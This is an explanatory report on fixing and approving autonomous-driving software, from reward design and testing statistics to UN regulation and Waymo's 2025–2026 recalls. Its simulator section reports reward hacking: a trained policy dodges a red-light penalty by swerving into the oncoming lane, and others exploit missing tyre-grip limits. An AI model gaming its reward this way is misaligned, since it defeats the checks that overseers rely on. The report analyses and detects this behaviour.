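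*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a more direct warning about moving from a simulator to the road. On a closed track, a full-size car using software that had been through closed-loop training drove towards a pedestrian dummy and passed it safely in two of five runs. On camera recordings from the track, 64.5% of the software's planned paths were free of collisions at the critical moments, down from 78.1% before the training. A version trained on recorded situations reached 98.9%. The researchers suspect that the closed-loop training put too much emphasis on the first point of the planned path. Five runs are too few for a firm conclusion, and closed-loop training doesn't always use a reward, but the result shows that more training can make driving software worse.

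Waymo's robotaxis are better evidence that reinforcement learning can be part of a working system. In what Waymo calls its inner learning loop, the Driver practises in the Simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions, while the Critic judges the driving. Unlike the outer loop, the inner loop can start without a failure on the road. The readable list of objects in Waymo's model also helps because a program can check a reward against it, for example by calculating the distance to a pedestrian.

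Waymo's cars also learn from recorded driving, and a separate safety layer checks their paths. Waymo hasn't published the reward, the amount of simulated practice, or a comparison of the Driver with and without the inner loop. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the cars' safety comes from reinforcement learning. The methods in the 2022 experiment may also differ greatly from what Waymo uses now.

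### Why a simple reward goes wrong

Suppose a car is waiting to join a busy road, and the simulation lasts 20 seconds. The only reward is a deduction of 100 points for a collision. (These numbers are invented.)

| Behaviour | Collision risk | Distance in light traffic | Distance in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0% | 0 m | 0 m |
| Wait for a safe gap | 0.1% | 100 m | 10 m |
| Cut in | 1% | 200 m | 200 m |

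The expected rewards are 0 for standing still, −0.1 for waiting for a gap, and −1 for cutting in, so the car learns to stand still. It may stay stuck there, because a car that stops trying after early crashes gets little chance to learn that some gaps are safe. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists this kind of trap as a common result of oversimplified rewards.

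Engineers might then add a bonus of 0.02 points per metre. In light traffic, standing still earns 0 as before, but waiting for a gap now earns 1.9 and cutting in earns 3, so the car learns to cut in. A smaller bonus, between 0.001 and 0.009, would make it wait for a safe gap.

In heavy traffic, no bonus makes waiting for a gap the best choice. Waiting scores higher than standing still only if the bonus is above 0.01, but cutting in scores higher than waiting once the bonus exceeds about 0.005. Raising the collision penalty doesn't help, because it raises both thresholds by the same factor. The engineers have to add a new term to the reward, such as a deduction for making another driver brake hard, and decide how hard the braking must be to trigger it.

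Lu and colleagues observed a milder version of both problems. Their reward-only policy covered between 71% and 78% of the distance the human drove, depending on the training scenes, and in one scene it slowed in a junction and another vehicle hit it from behind. A small bonus for progress made the combined policy cover more distance with little loss of safety, but a large bonus worsened its performance.

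*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) criticises adding everything up into one number, because the sum hides which goals matter most. It proposes ranking the goals by priority. That would stop a car from taking a serious risk to save a few seconds. But if avoiding collisions always came first, the car in this example would stand still again, so somebody would have to decide how small a risk the car may ignore.

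### What engineers design instead of fixes

Rewards replace a lot of detailed programming. Gigaflow's cars learned to take turns at a merge and to make a three-point turn around an obstruction without being programmed to do either. A single penalty for collisions also applies at every junction, including in situations that no engineer wrote a rule for.

Reinforcement learning shifts engineers' decisions to the reward and the training setup. Sisask and colleagues' reward has eight parts, each with its own range of weights or a fixed value, and a penalty for accelerating at more than 3 metres per second squared. They also decided that traffic lights would be off in half of the training scenes, that pedestrians would follow fixed paths, and which steering angles the car could use. Software can make some of these choices, as in Waabi's automatic search for difficult scenes.

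None of the eight parts covers a stopped school bus. To fix that failure, someone would have to add buses with flashing lights and stop arms to the simulator, write a penalty for passing them, and include the exception for divided roads. The penalty and its exception amount to the same traffic rule that an engineer would write for a modular system. Through training, the software would then learn how to stop smoothly in rain or with a lorry close behind, which an engineer would otherwise have to program.

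Some rules are hard to turn into a penalty. For example, Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to calculate whether a car gave way at a line, although a person watching could usually tell.

### Learning the reward

If people can recognise good driving but can't write a formula for it, engineers can train a model to predict their judgements. People watch pairs of drives and choose the better one, and training fits a reward $R$ so that

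$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

If drive A scores two points more than drive B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. People's preferences can capture things like rudeness that are difficult to define. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses them to correct a reward that a person has already written, while keeping the parts that work.

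But people judge the clip they are shown, and a clip rarely reveals a small risk. If cutting in causes a crash once in 100 attempts, someone who watches ten clips of it has about a 90% chance of seeing only quick, successful merges.

A critic can score far more driving than people can, but using its scores as a reward makes its errors more serious, even if it shares no blind spots with the driver. Suppose it wrongly approves one dangerous kind of manoeuvre out of 1,000. A critic that only checks recordings would miss that manoeuvre, which may be rare, but one that supplies the reward would give it a high score, and training would make it more common.

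*Improving While Deployed* (2026) describes a related problem. As training changes the paths a driver proposes, they may become less like the paths its scoring model was trained on, and the scores may become unreliable. Engineers can update the scoring model, but only with new judgements from people or another independent source.

Another option is to reward driving that resembles human driving. *SPACeR* (2025) does this with a learned model of human traffic, because cars that only maximise a reward can behave in ways that people don't expect. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) combine self-play with a small amount of human driving data in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. Both approaches should help a car fit in with human drivers, but they could also teach it common bad habits.

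### Exploiting the simulator

Training reinforces any behaviour that scores well, even if it works only because of a flaw in the reward or the simulator. Researchers call this reward hacking. In Sisask and colleagues' simulator, a red light was a coloured line across the lane entering a junction, and a car lost points if it touched the line. Their policy sometimes steered the car into the oncoming lane, around the end of the line and through the junction without a penalty. They suggest adding a penalty for driving through a junction on red. Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights, although its reward was apparently very similar, so engineers can't predict from the reward alone whether a car will exploit a flaw.

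The same team's early policies also took sharp bends at impossible speeds, because the simulator had no limit on tyre grip. On a real road, the highest speed in a bend of radius $r$ is roughly

$$v=\sqrt{\mu g r}$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a radius of 10 metres and $\mu=1$, that is about 36 km/h. The researchers added this limit and varied $\mu$ between 0.7 and 1.3 without giving the policy its value. They also varied the car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10%. Without that variation, their policies steered too much or too little in CARLA and made hardly any progress. Random variation stops a policy from relying on one exact simulator, but only in the respects that engineers think to vary.

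Self-play has its own flaw, because the other drivers are copies of the same policy and may share its odd behaviour. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenes with one car on a main road and another behind a give-way line, on course to collide. In 59% of the scenes, the car on the main road gave way. No cars collided, so the reward did not penalise this behaviour, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene, which suggests that it had been ignoring them.

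Hiding an input in this way is one way to detect such problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends another: measuring the software's performance on the real task separately from the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the car runs more red lights, something is wrong with the reward.

Developers can also test the policy in a different simulator. CARLA has its own check for red-light violations, and it flagged cars that had lost no points in training. Sisask and colleagues had to watch 110 of the violations to find out what caused them. About 84% happened because CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. The other 16% were the trick with the oncoming lane, so counting every violation as the trick would have made it look about six times as common as it was.

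A second simulator helps only if it checks for errors that the first one misses. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that nuPlan's score doesn't penalize red-light violations and rewards progress, so a car that had learned to run red lights could even score better there.

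## Testing a repair and approving its release

A patch can pass its tests without removing the fault, and extra training can make a car drive worse on streets it used to handle well. Engineers therefore have to test the whole new version, including the driving they didn't mean to change, and someone has to decide whether the results are good enough to release it to the fleet.

### From a replay to the road

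The checks usually run from cheap and narrow to expensive and broad:

1. **Replay the failure.** Engineers run the new version through the recorded scene in a simulator. If the car still passes the school bus, they can stop there.
2. **Vary it.** They change the light, the weather, the traffic and the position of the bus. Some variations should be scenes in which stopping would be wrong, such as a bus parked with its lights off.
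3. **Run the regression suite.** This is a stored collection of scenes that earlier versions handled correctly, plus scenes that engineers added after earlier repairs.
4. **Simulate at scale.** The car drives a very large distance in ordinary simulated traffic, which may reveal failures that no engineer thought of testing for.
5. **Drive on a closed course.** A real car approaches a real bus, with dummies instead of children. This tests the sensors, brakes and tyres, which a simulator only approximates.
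6. **Release to part of the fleet.** A small share of the cars carries passengers with the new version while the rest keep the old one.
7. **Watch.** Engineers compare the new version's driving with what the tests predicted, and withdraw it if it does worse.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one simulated part of this sequence. Waymo's engineers run each candidate version of the software through a set of scenes and record collisions and serious injuries. They reuse some scenes from earlier releases and create others when the cars' operating conditions change. These tests are good at catching old failures that return, but they can't include failures that nobody has encountered or imagined.

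### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose the old software passed a stopped school bus once in every 1,000 encounters. After the repair, the car stops correctly 500 times in a row. This is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the old software had a 61% chance of doing the same ($0.999^{500}\approx 0.61$).

More generally, if a car fails with probability $p$ at each encounter and the encounters are independent, its chance of getting through $n$ of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any $p$ that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The limit is where

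$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, engineers need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show that the new version fails less than once in 1,000 encounters. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000, they need about 30,000.

These figures assume the car never fails during the test. If it fails once, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, so engineers would need 4,700 encounters instead of 3,000 to make the same claim.

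A good repair can also fail such a test. Software that is ten times better than the old version has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a failure, while software that is 100 times better has a 74% chance. To prove a tenfold improvement, engineers therefore need either a repair that is much better than tenfold or a much longer test that tolerates a few failures.

### When encounters aren't independent

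The rule of three assumes that encounters are independent, but a robotaxi fleet meets the same buses on the same streets every school day. Suppose the 3,000 clean encounters took place on 100 streets, 30 on each, and the car always does the same thing on a given street. The engineers then have only 100 independent trials, and can conclude only that the car fails on fewer than about 3% of streets.

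Real driving lies somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for grouped data:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of encounters per street, and $\rho$ measures how similar the results on one street are, from 0 (no more alike than on different streets) to 1 (identical). Even with $\rho=0.1$, the 3,000 encounters provide only as much information as about 770 independent ones. The upper bound is then one failure in about 256 encounters, roughly four times the rate the engineers hoped to rule out.

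Simulated encounters can depend on each other even more. A program can produce 3,000 variations of the failed scene overnight, but they all share the same model of the bus and the same simulated camera. A flaw in either affects every test in the same way, so running 30,000 variations wouldn't correct for it. The scenes also become weaker evidence if engineers keep adjusting the software until it passes them, because the software may overfit to those scenes.

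The encounters must also resemble the ones the car will have in service. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a short contribution to a system safety mailing list, Thomas (2016) adds that test miles must cover the same conditions as human driving, and equally often. If the car handles three thousand encounters without error on dry afternoons in May, engineers still learn little about how it will perform on a wet morning in December.

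Strictly speaking, the safety evidence for each new version also has to be gathered from scratch, because retraining may have changed the car's behaviour in any situation. But a company that updates its software often can't realistically discard everything it learned from the previous version. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains that Waymo combines tests of the new version with whatever data from earlier versions is still relevant to the new version's behaviour, and notes that the two kinds of data can justify different degrees of confidence. This is a sensible compromise, but it relies on somebody's judgement that the behaviour in question hasn't changed.

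### RAND's calculation for deaths

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of RAND, a US research organisation, applied the same reasoning to fatal crashes. In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher death rate, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a single death (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million). This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

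If driverless cars were 20% safer than people, a test would need about 5 billion miles of driving, or 225 years, to have a 50% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. To measure a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%, researchers would have to count about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers of self-driving cars "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before releasing them. They wanted other ways to show that the cars are safe, and regulations that can change as the technology does.

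Waymo's cars have since driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, so the fleet's total could plausibly reach the 275 million miles. But that total spans many software versions. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would need about 69 weeks to cover the distance with one version, which is probably far longer than a company would want to wait before its next update.

Injuries are easier to count. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same fleet could drive the minimum distance of about 3.9 million miles in a week. Engineers can therefore compare releases on injuries and minor crashes, then use those results to judge the risk of deaths. This works if severe and minor crashes have similar causes. It could miss the danger in an update that prevents many scraped bumpers but stops the car from detecting pedestrians in rare lighting conditions.

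### An update that fixes 100 scenes and breaks 40

Suppose a regression suite has 10,000 scenes and the old software fails 300 of them. An update corrects 100 of these failures but breaks 40 scenes that the old version passed. Failures fall to 240, and the pass rate rises from 97.0% to 97.6%. Someone who reads only the pass rate couldn't tell this update from one that corrected 60 scenes and broke none.

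Whether the update is an improvement depends on what kind of scenes they are. The severity weights below are invented.

| Failure | Corrected | Broken | Severity weight | Change in weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking hard for no reason | 80 | 30 | 1 | −50 |
| Passing a stopped school bus | 20 | 6 | 50 | −700 |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0 | 4 | 1,000 | +4,000 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | | +3,250 |

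The update removes 60 failures overall, but the four new collisions with pedestrians outweigh everything it corrects. Most engineers would probably reject it.

The answer can change again when scenes are weighted by how often they occur on the road, because engineers deliberately collect unusual scenes for the test suite. If the four pedestrian scenes are each ten times rarer in real traffic than the others, they add only 400 to the total, and the weighted sum falls by 350, so the update now looks beneficial. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) likewise requires risk-based tests to consider both the likelihood and the severity of failures. But the rarer a scene is, the less anyone knows about how often it happens, so the verdict may depend on the least certain number in the calculation. Engineers could instead refuse any release with a new failure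 of this severity, and fix the failures in the four pedestrian scenes first.

Some of the 40 may not be regressions. In Huai and colleagues' tests of Apollo, 3% of scenes produced a collision in some runs but not in others. If 10,000 scenes contained the same share, about 300 could change from pass to fail even if the software stayed the same. Engineers can distinguish regressions from this random variation by running both versions several times in each scene whose result changed.

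Published repairs of driving software show that regressions of this size are realistic. CorrectAD's retraining caused one new failure for every two it fixed, while FixDrive's rules broke none of the official test scenes that Apollo had already finished. The two studies used different software and scenes, so comparing them doesn't establish how much safer a rule is than retraining. But because retraining can cause catastrophic forgetting, engineers have good reason to test a retrained network more widely than one new rule.

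A company that forbade all regressions would hardly ever release an update. If each of 10,000 scenes had even a one in 1,000 chance of getting worse, an update would break about ten scenes on average, and the chance of breaking none would be about one in 22,000. It makes more sense to allow a few new cases of needless braking but no new cases in which the car hits a person.

### Releasing to part of the fleet

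Favarò and colleagues treat the way Waymo releases a new software version as part of the safety decision. Waymo can exclude conditions in which it is less confident in the software, such as denser fog, and introduce the version gradually, car by car and city by city. It can also cap the fleet's mileage and decide how to divide the miles among cities. These measures reduce the number of people exposed to any fault that was missed before release.

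How much a company learns from a partial release depends on how often the situation occurs. Imagine a fleet of 4,000 cars that each meet a stopped school bus once every ten school days. If the company gives the new version to 5% of the cars, those 200 cars will have 20 encounters a day, or 100 in a school week. If the update has made the cars pass one bus in ten, the company will almost certainly find out within the week. But if they still pass one bus in 1,000, as they did with the old version, there is a 90% chance of seeing no failures that week.

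At that pace, the 200 cars would need 150 school days, most of a US school year, to collect 3,000 encounters. The whole fleet would need fewer than eight days. A partial release is therefore good at catching large mistakes, but rare ones are likely to appear only after every car has the update. If the release is in July, the cars may meet hardly any school buses.

The last check is to monitor the fleet and compare what happens on the road with what the tests predicted. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) described monitoring whether the cars meet the metrics used to approve them. The comparison helps engineers judge the tests as well as the car. If the simulator predicted one illegal pass of a school bus in 10,000 encounters and the fleet has five in the first 1,000, engineers should doubt the simulator's other predictions too.

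### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo applies the same kind of review to safety-relevant software updates, new cities and new vehicle models. Favarò and colleagues, who all worked at Waymo, set out the twelve criteria for it. Six of them bear directly on a repair to the school bus failure:

| Criterion | What reviewers could ask about the repair |
|---|---|
| Rules of the road | Have engineers turned the school bus law into requirements they can test, and how often does the car break them? |
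| Impeded progress | Does the car now stop needlessly and hold up traffic? |
| Predicted collision risk | How does the expected collision rate compare with that of human drivers and of earlier releases? |
| Vulnerable road users | How does the car behave close to children on foot? |
| Conservative severity estimates | What is the worst that could plausibly have happened in the original failure? |
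| Field safety | Do new dangers appear once the cars are in service? |

The other six cover system safety, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, conflicts that other road users start, situations with a high risk of injury, and management of known risks.

Using these criteria together is useful because a change that improves the result on one can worsen it on another. A version that stopped for every yellow vehicle would do well on school buses and badly on impeded progress. The severity criterion also corrects a weakness of crash statistics, because an illegal pass counts as serious even if no child was crossing.

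Waymo still averages some results. In the test of conflicts that others start, it grades whole groups of scenes by comparing the car with a model of an attentive human driver, so better results in some scenes can make up for worse results in others. Such a grade could hide the pedestrian collisions in the regression example, but the criteria that examine severe situations and individual bugs give reviewers another chance to find them.

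### What people decide

No formula combines the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues call the process a "qualitative aggregation" of the remaining risk, and no criterion has formal priority over the others. A single event can still stop a release, and they report that this has happened.

Each test method has an owner, who recommends targets and writes a report on the new version. A steering committee of senior managers and technical leaders reviews the reports and recommends a decision. A safety board then approves or rejects the release and decides how many miles the cars may drive and where. A separate team documents the process and looks for weaknesses in it.

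Waymo sets the targets before each review, which makes it harder to lower them for a version that people are eager to release. But Favarò and colleagues don't publish the targets, so outsiders can't tell how many illegal passes per 1,000 school buses Waymo would accept. All the reviewers they describe work at Waymo. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after discussing more precisely what to measure. That order is logical, but until then each company sets its own standard.

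Software already drives the simulated miles behind these reports, counts the collisions and compares each release with the last. It could presumably write a first draft of each report as well. People still make the judgments, such as whether fewer illegal passes justify more needless stops, or whether 3,000 clean encounters in Phoenix are enough for a release in Boston.

### Approval before release or recall afterwards

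Some countries also require outside review by law. Europe, Japan and many others use type approval, in which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The United States uses self-certification, in which manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet federal safety standards and the regulator intervenes later if something is wrong.

Two UN regulations in force since 2021 apply type approval to software. The first, *UN R156*, covers how manufacturers manage software updates. It defines an identification number for the software that matters to a vehicle's approval, so that an authority can tell which approved software a car should be running. The second, Regulation 157, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. It has its own provisions on software updates and on extending an approval when the vehicle type changes.

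*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that Regulation 157 and the EU's rules for driverless systems both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, with human driving as the baseline. So neither requires error-free software. The EU rules also require manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime, so they are responsible for the safety of later updates too.

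In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted wider rules for systems that do the whole driving task. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle cybersecurity company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the requirements come in two legal forms. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries that write the requirements into their own law, including those that use self-certification.

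According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will need audited safety management for the whole life of the system, and will have to record safety-relevant data, monitor how the cars drive and report the results. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. WP.29's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describes an approach relying more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. This approach suits software that changes every few weeks better than a single test of a finished car does, but it also makes the approval authority more dependent on evidence that the manufacturer selects.

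Regulation 185 was not yet in force in late 2026. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. The regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and only if no more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

Monitoring will depend on what manufacturers measure. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises an October 2026 European Commission presentation on warning signs before crashes. The presentation used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. Both are promising signs of danger, but neither would reveal the school bus failure.

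The global regulation doesn't apply automatically in the United States. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting such a regulation. A country can decline by notifying WP.29 in writing and giving its reasons. NHTSA is separately updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is accepting comments until July 2027.

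For now, the main federal tool is the recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, notify owners and provide a free remedy. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall. The remedy may be a software update, which the company can install without prior federal approval. States can add conditions. For example, a Waymo filing shows that California's motor vehicle department approved the company's operating area and its newer vehicle model.

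### Whether a car may change its own software

None of these rules allows a car to alter its own driving software without prior review. The obstacle is clearest under type approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records the UN working party on automated vehicles' position that a new version of AI software relevant to a vehicle's approval must itself be approved. A car that changed its weights while driving would create an unapproved version. Authorities could also no longer use its identification number to determine what software it was running.

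According to GlobalAutoRegs, an expert had raised this problem with the working party by 2021, saying that learning in an individual vehicle, as opposed to the whole fleet, was an issue for regulation. GlobalAutoRegs also records that in 2023 an expert from the UN's telecommunications agency advised the working party to consider banning such learning altogether.

WP.29's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) makes the milder recommendation that AI software updates should not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. This wording allows small adaptations, but it is hard to judge from the weights how much a function has changed. Fang and colleagues' method for adapting to fog alters only a tiny share of the weights, yet that could be enough to change whether a car stops for a faint red light.

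In the United States, by contrast, federal law doesn't require driving software to be reviewed before release, so a car that rewrote its own software wouldn't be avoiding a required federal approval. The manufacturer would still be responsible for any defect, and it would have to tell NHTSA which cars had the defect even though no two of them ran the same software. Existing safety standards and state permit rules might also restrict such changes.

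The rules may become more flexible. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities regulate how a manufacturer develops, tests and changes its AI, so that each model update would not need a new approval. Engineers could then release a school bus repair sooner, though the manufacturer, not the car, would still review it. Japan has asked for end-to-end systems to be considered separately, because investigators may be unable to reproduce their failures or find the cause.

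GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working group on automated driving has listed "system updates and thresholds" for further work, and that the group's final drafts for the next round of amendments are due by January 2029.

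## How faults in robotaxi fleets were repaired in 2025 and 2026

Waymo recalled its robotaxis several times in 2025 and 2026. For each recall, it had to give NHTSA an account of the defect, with dates and a description of the remedy. These accounts are Waymo's own, and they contain much more about dates and decisions than about methods. Readers can still compare them with what schools, police and journalists recorded on the street.

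### School buses: a regression

Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, and the company traced this to a regression. According to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The feature caused no such failures until the software release of 20 August 2025, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September.

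That release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the path while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

A car should wait for a stopped school bus and avoid blocking it. The fault was in which goal took priority when the new predictions brought the two into conflict. ARIEL looks for similar conflicts among hand-written rules. An engineer who reviewed only the change to prediction could easily have missed its effect on the car's behavior around school buses. Waymo's account doesn't explain why the tests before the release missed the fault.

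In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's own monitoring detected this, but engineers established only later that it was the first case of this fault. In October, they analysed a rise in such events, found the cause and wrote a correction. On 30 October, a company committee decided to release it as a hotfix, an update outside the normal schedule. Every affected car had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first event. Waymo doesn't mention whether its Critic played any part.

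Outsiders were collecting evidence at the same time. NHTSA opened a federal investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses film cars that fail to stop. The Austin school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo vehicles and Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

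The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. It complained that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required", as quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had complied with the district's request, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall.

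Waymo announced the recall on 5 December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient and refused to suspend service around schools. The recall put the repair on the public record but made no further changes to the 3,067 vehicles it covered, because they all already had the new software.

### Why violations continued after the fix

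On 19 December, a Waymo in Austin slowed down but didn't stop while an adult and a child were crossing in front of a school bus. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* reported that the school district's cameras had by then recorded at least 22 violations that school year, seven of them with children visible. Waymo replied that it had seen "material improvement" since the update and had worked with the district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions. This data collection suggests that its engineers suspected a second problem in how the cars recognise a bus's signals.

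The company brought two cars to a four-hour test with seven school buses from different manufacturers. According to an article in the records of the Oregon Legislature, the official who supplied the buses said that his staff had met every request but that "another two or three violations" followed. Education Week (2026) reported that by late January 2026, Austin's count of violations had reached 23 and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, had opened its own investigation.

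One of these violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes what happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo travelling in the opposite direction to a school bus on an undivided road was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

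The November hotfix could have worked as intended and still not prevented this incident, because the car had stopped and was waiting when a human assistant gave it the wrong answer. The software was also partly at fault, since it needed help to interpret flashing lights and two extended stop arms in clear daylight. Waymo could improve the software's recognition of these signals, train its assistants better, or keep the car stationary while it detects an extended stop arm, regardless of the assistant's answer. All three repairs differ from the one in the recall.

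In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy worked, into Waymo's software fix for robotaxis that ran school bus stop signs. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA opened it because "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents. The query isn't a finding that the fix failed, and the total number of incidents isn't public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

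The word "majority" is hard to interpret without the total, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the remedy was complete, while the period since then includes about 34 weeks of school. If there were 18 incidents in the first period and 34 in the second (both counts are invented), about 65% would have come after the remedy even though the weekly rate had halved. If the fleet also met more school buses per week in the second period, the rate per encounter would have fallen by more than half.

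The rate of violations in Austin appears to have fallen. The school district counted 19 between the start of the school year and late November, then four more in the two months to late January, which included the winter holidays. But Waymo had presented the hotfix as a remedy, so it should have done more than make violations less frequent.

Waymo replied to the query that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is evidence in its favour, since the period includes roughly five months of school. But a citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it, and the first known event, in September 2025, didn't lead to one. By the December recall, Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, while schools in Austin and Atlanta had documented 25 violations, some of which may have had other causes. Waymo hasn't said how many stopped school buses its cars have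 met since March, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from the absence of citations.

### Flooded roads: keeping the cars away

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* places the flooding in San Antonio, Texas.

Waymo began responding the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It used weather limits and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive, making them less likely to encounter a flood on a fast road. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles.

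Restricting where and when the cars drive is a sensible first step because it protects passengers immediately and doesn't change the driving software, so it can't cause the regressions that retraining can. But it doesn't repair the fault, so a car that meets deep water outside the restricted places and times may still slow down without stopping. The restrictions also depend on predicting where water will collect. They apparently fell short within weeks, because Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May after its cars had been entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

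Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall, and NHTSA told the company to submit an amended report describing it. Waymo hasn't explained what makes the remedy difficult. One likely problem is that a car's sensors can detect the water's surface more easily than its depth. A car can't safely stop for every large puddle on a 40 mph road, so the software has to distinguish dangerous floods from harmless ones.

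### Freeway construction zones: a repair that didn't last

The 13 construction-zone failures were clustered on three dates, probably because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same site. In Phoenix, Waymo recorded one on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

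In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars entered construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. Once inside, they could continue at speed. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up although there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance.

After the Phoenix incidents, the company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected closures and responded to them. When the Bay Area incidents followed soon after, it restricted freeway driving again until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes. In June, it recalled the 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human.

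Waymo's June software update was meant to help its cars recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow down when they might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures earlier and let remote assistants do more for a car that entered one. It installed the update between 16 and 29 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June. It published no test results with the filing.

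The failures returned in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises a later filing that lists eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports two incidents that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dates to 5 and 6 November. In the first, three cars entered a construction zone. In the second, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

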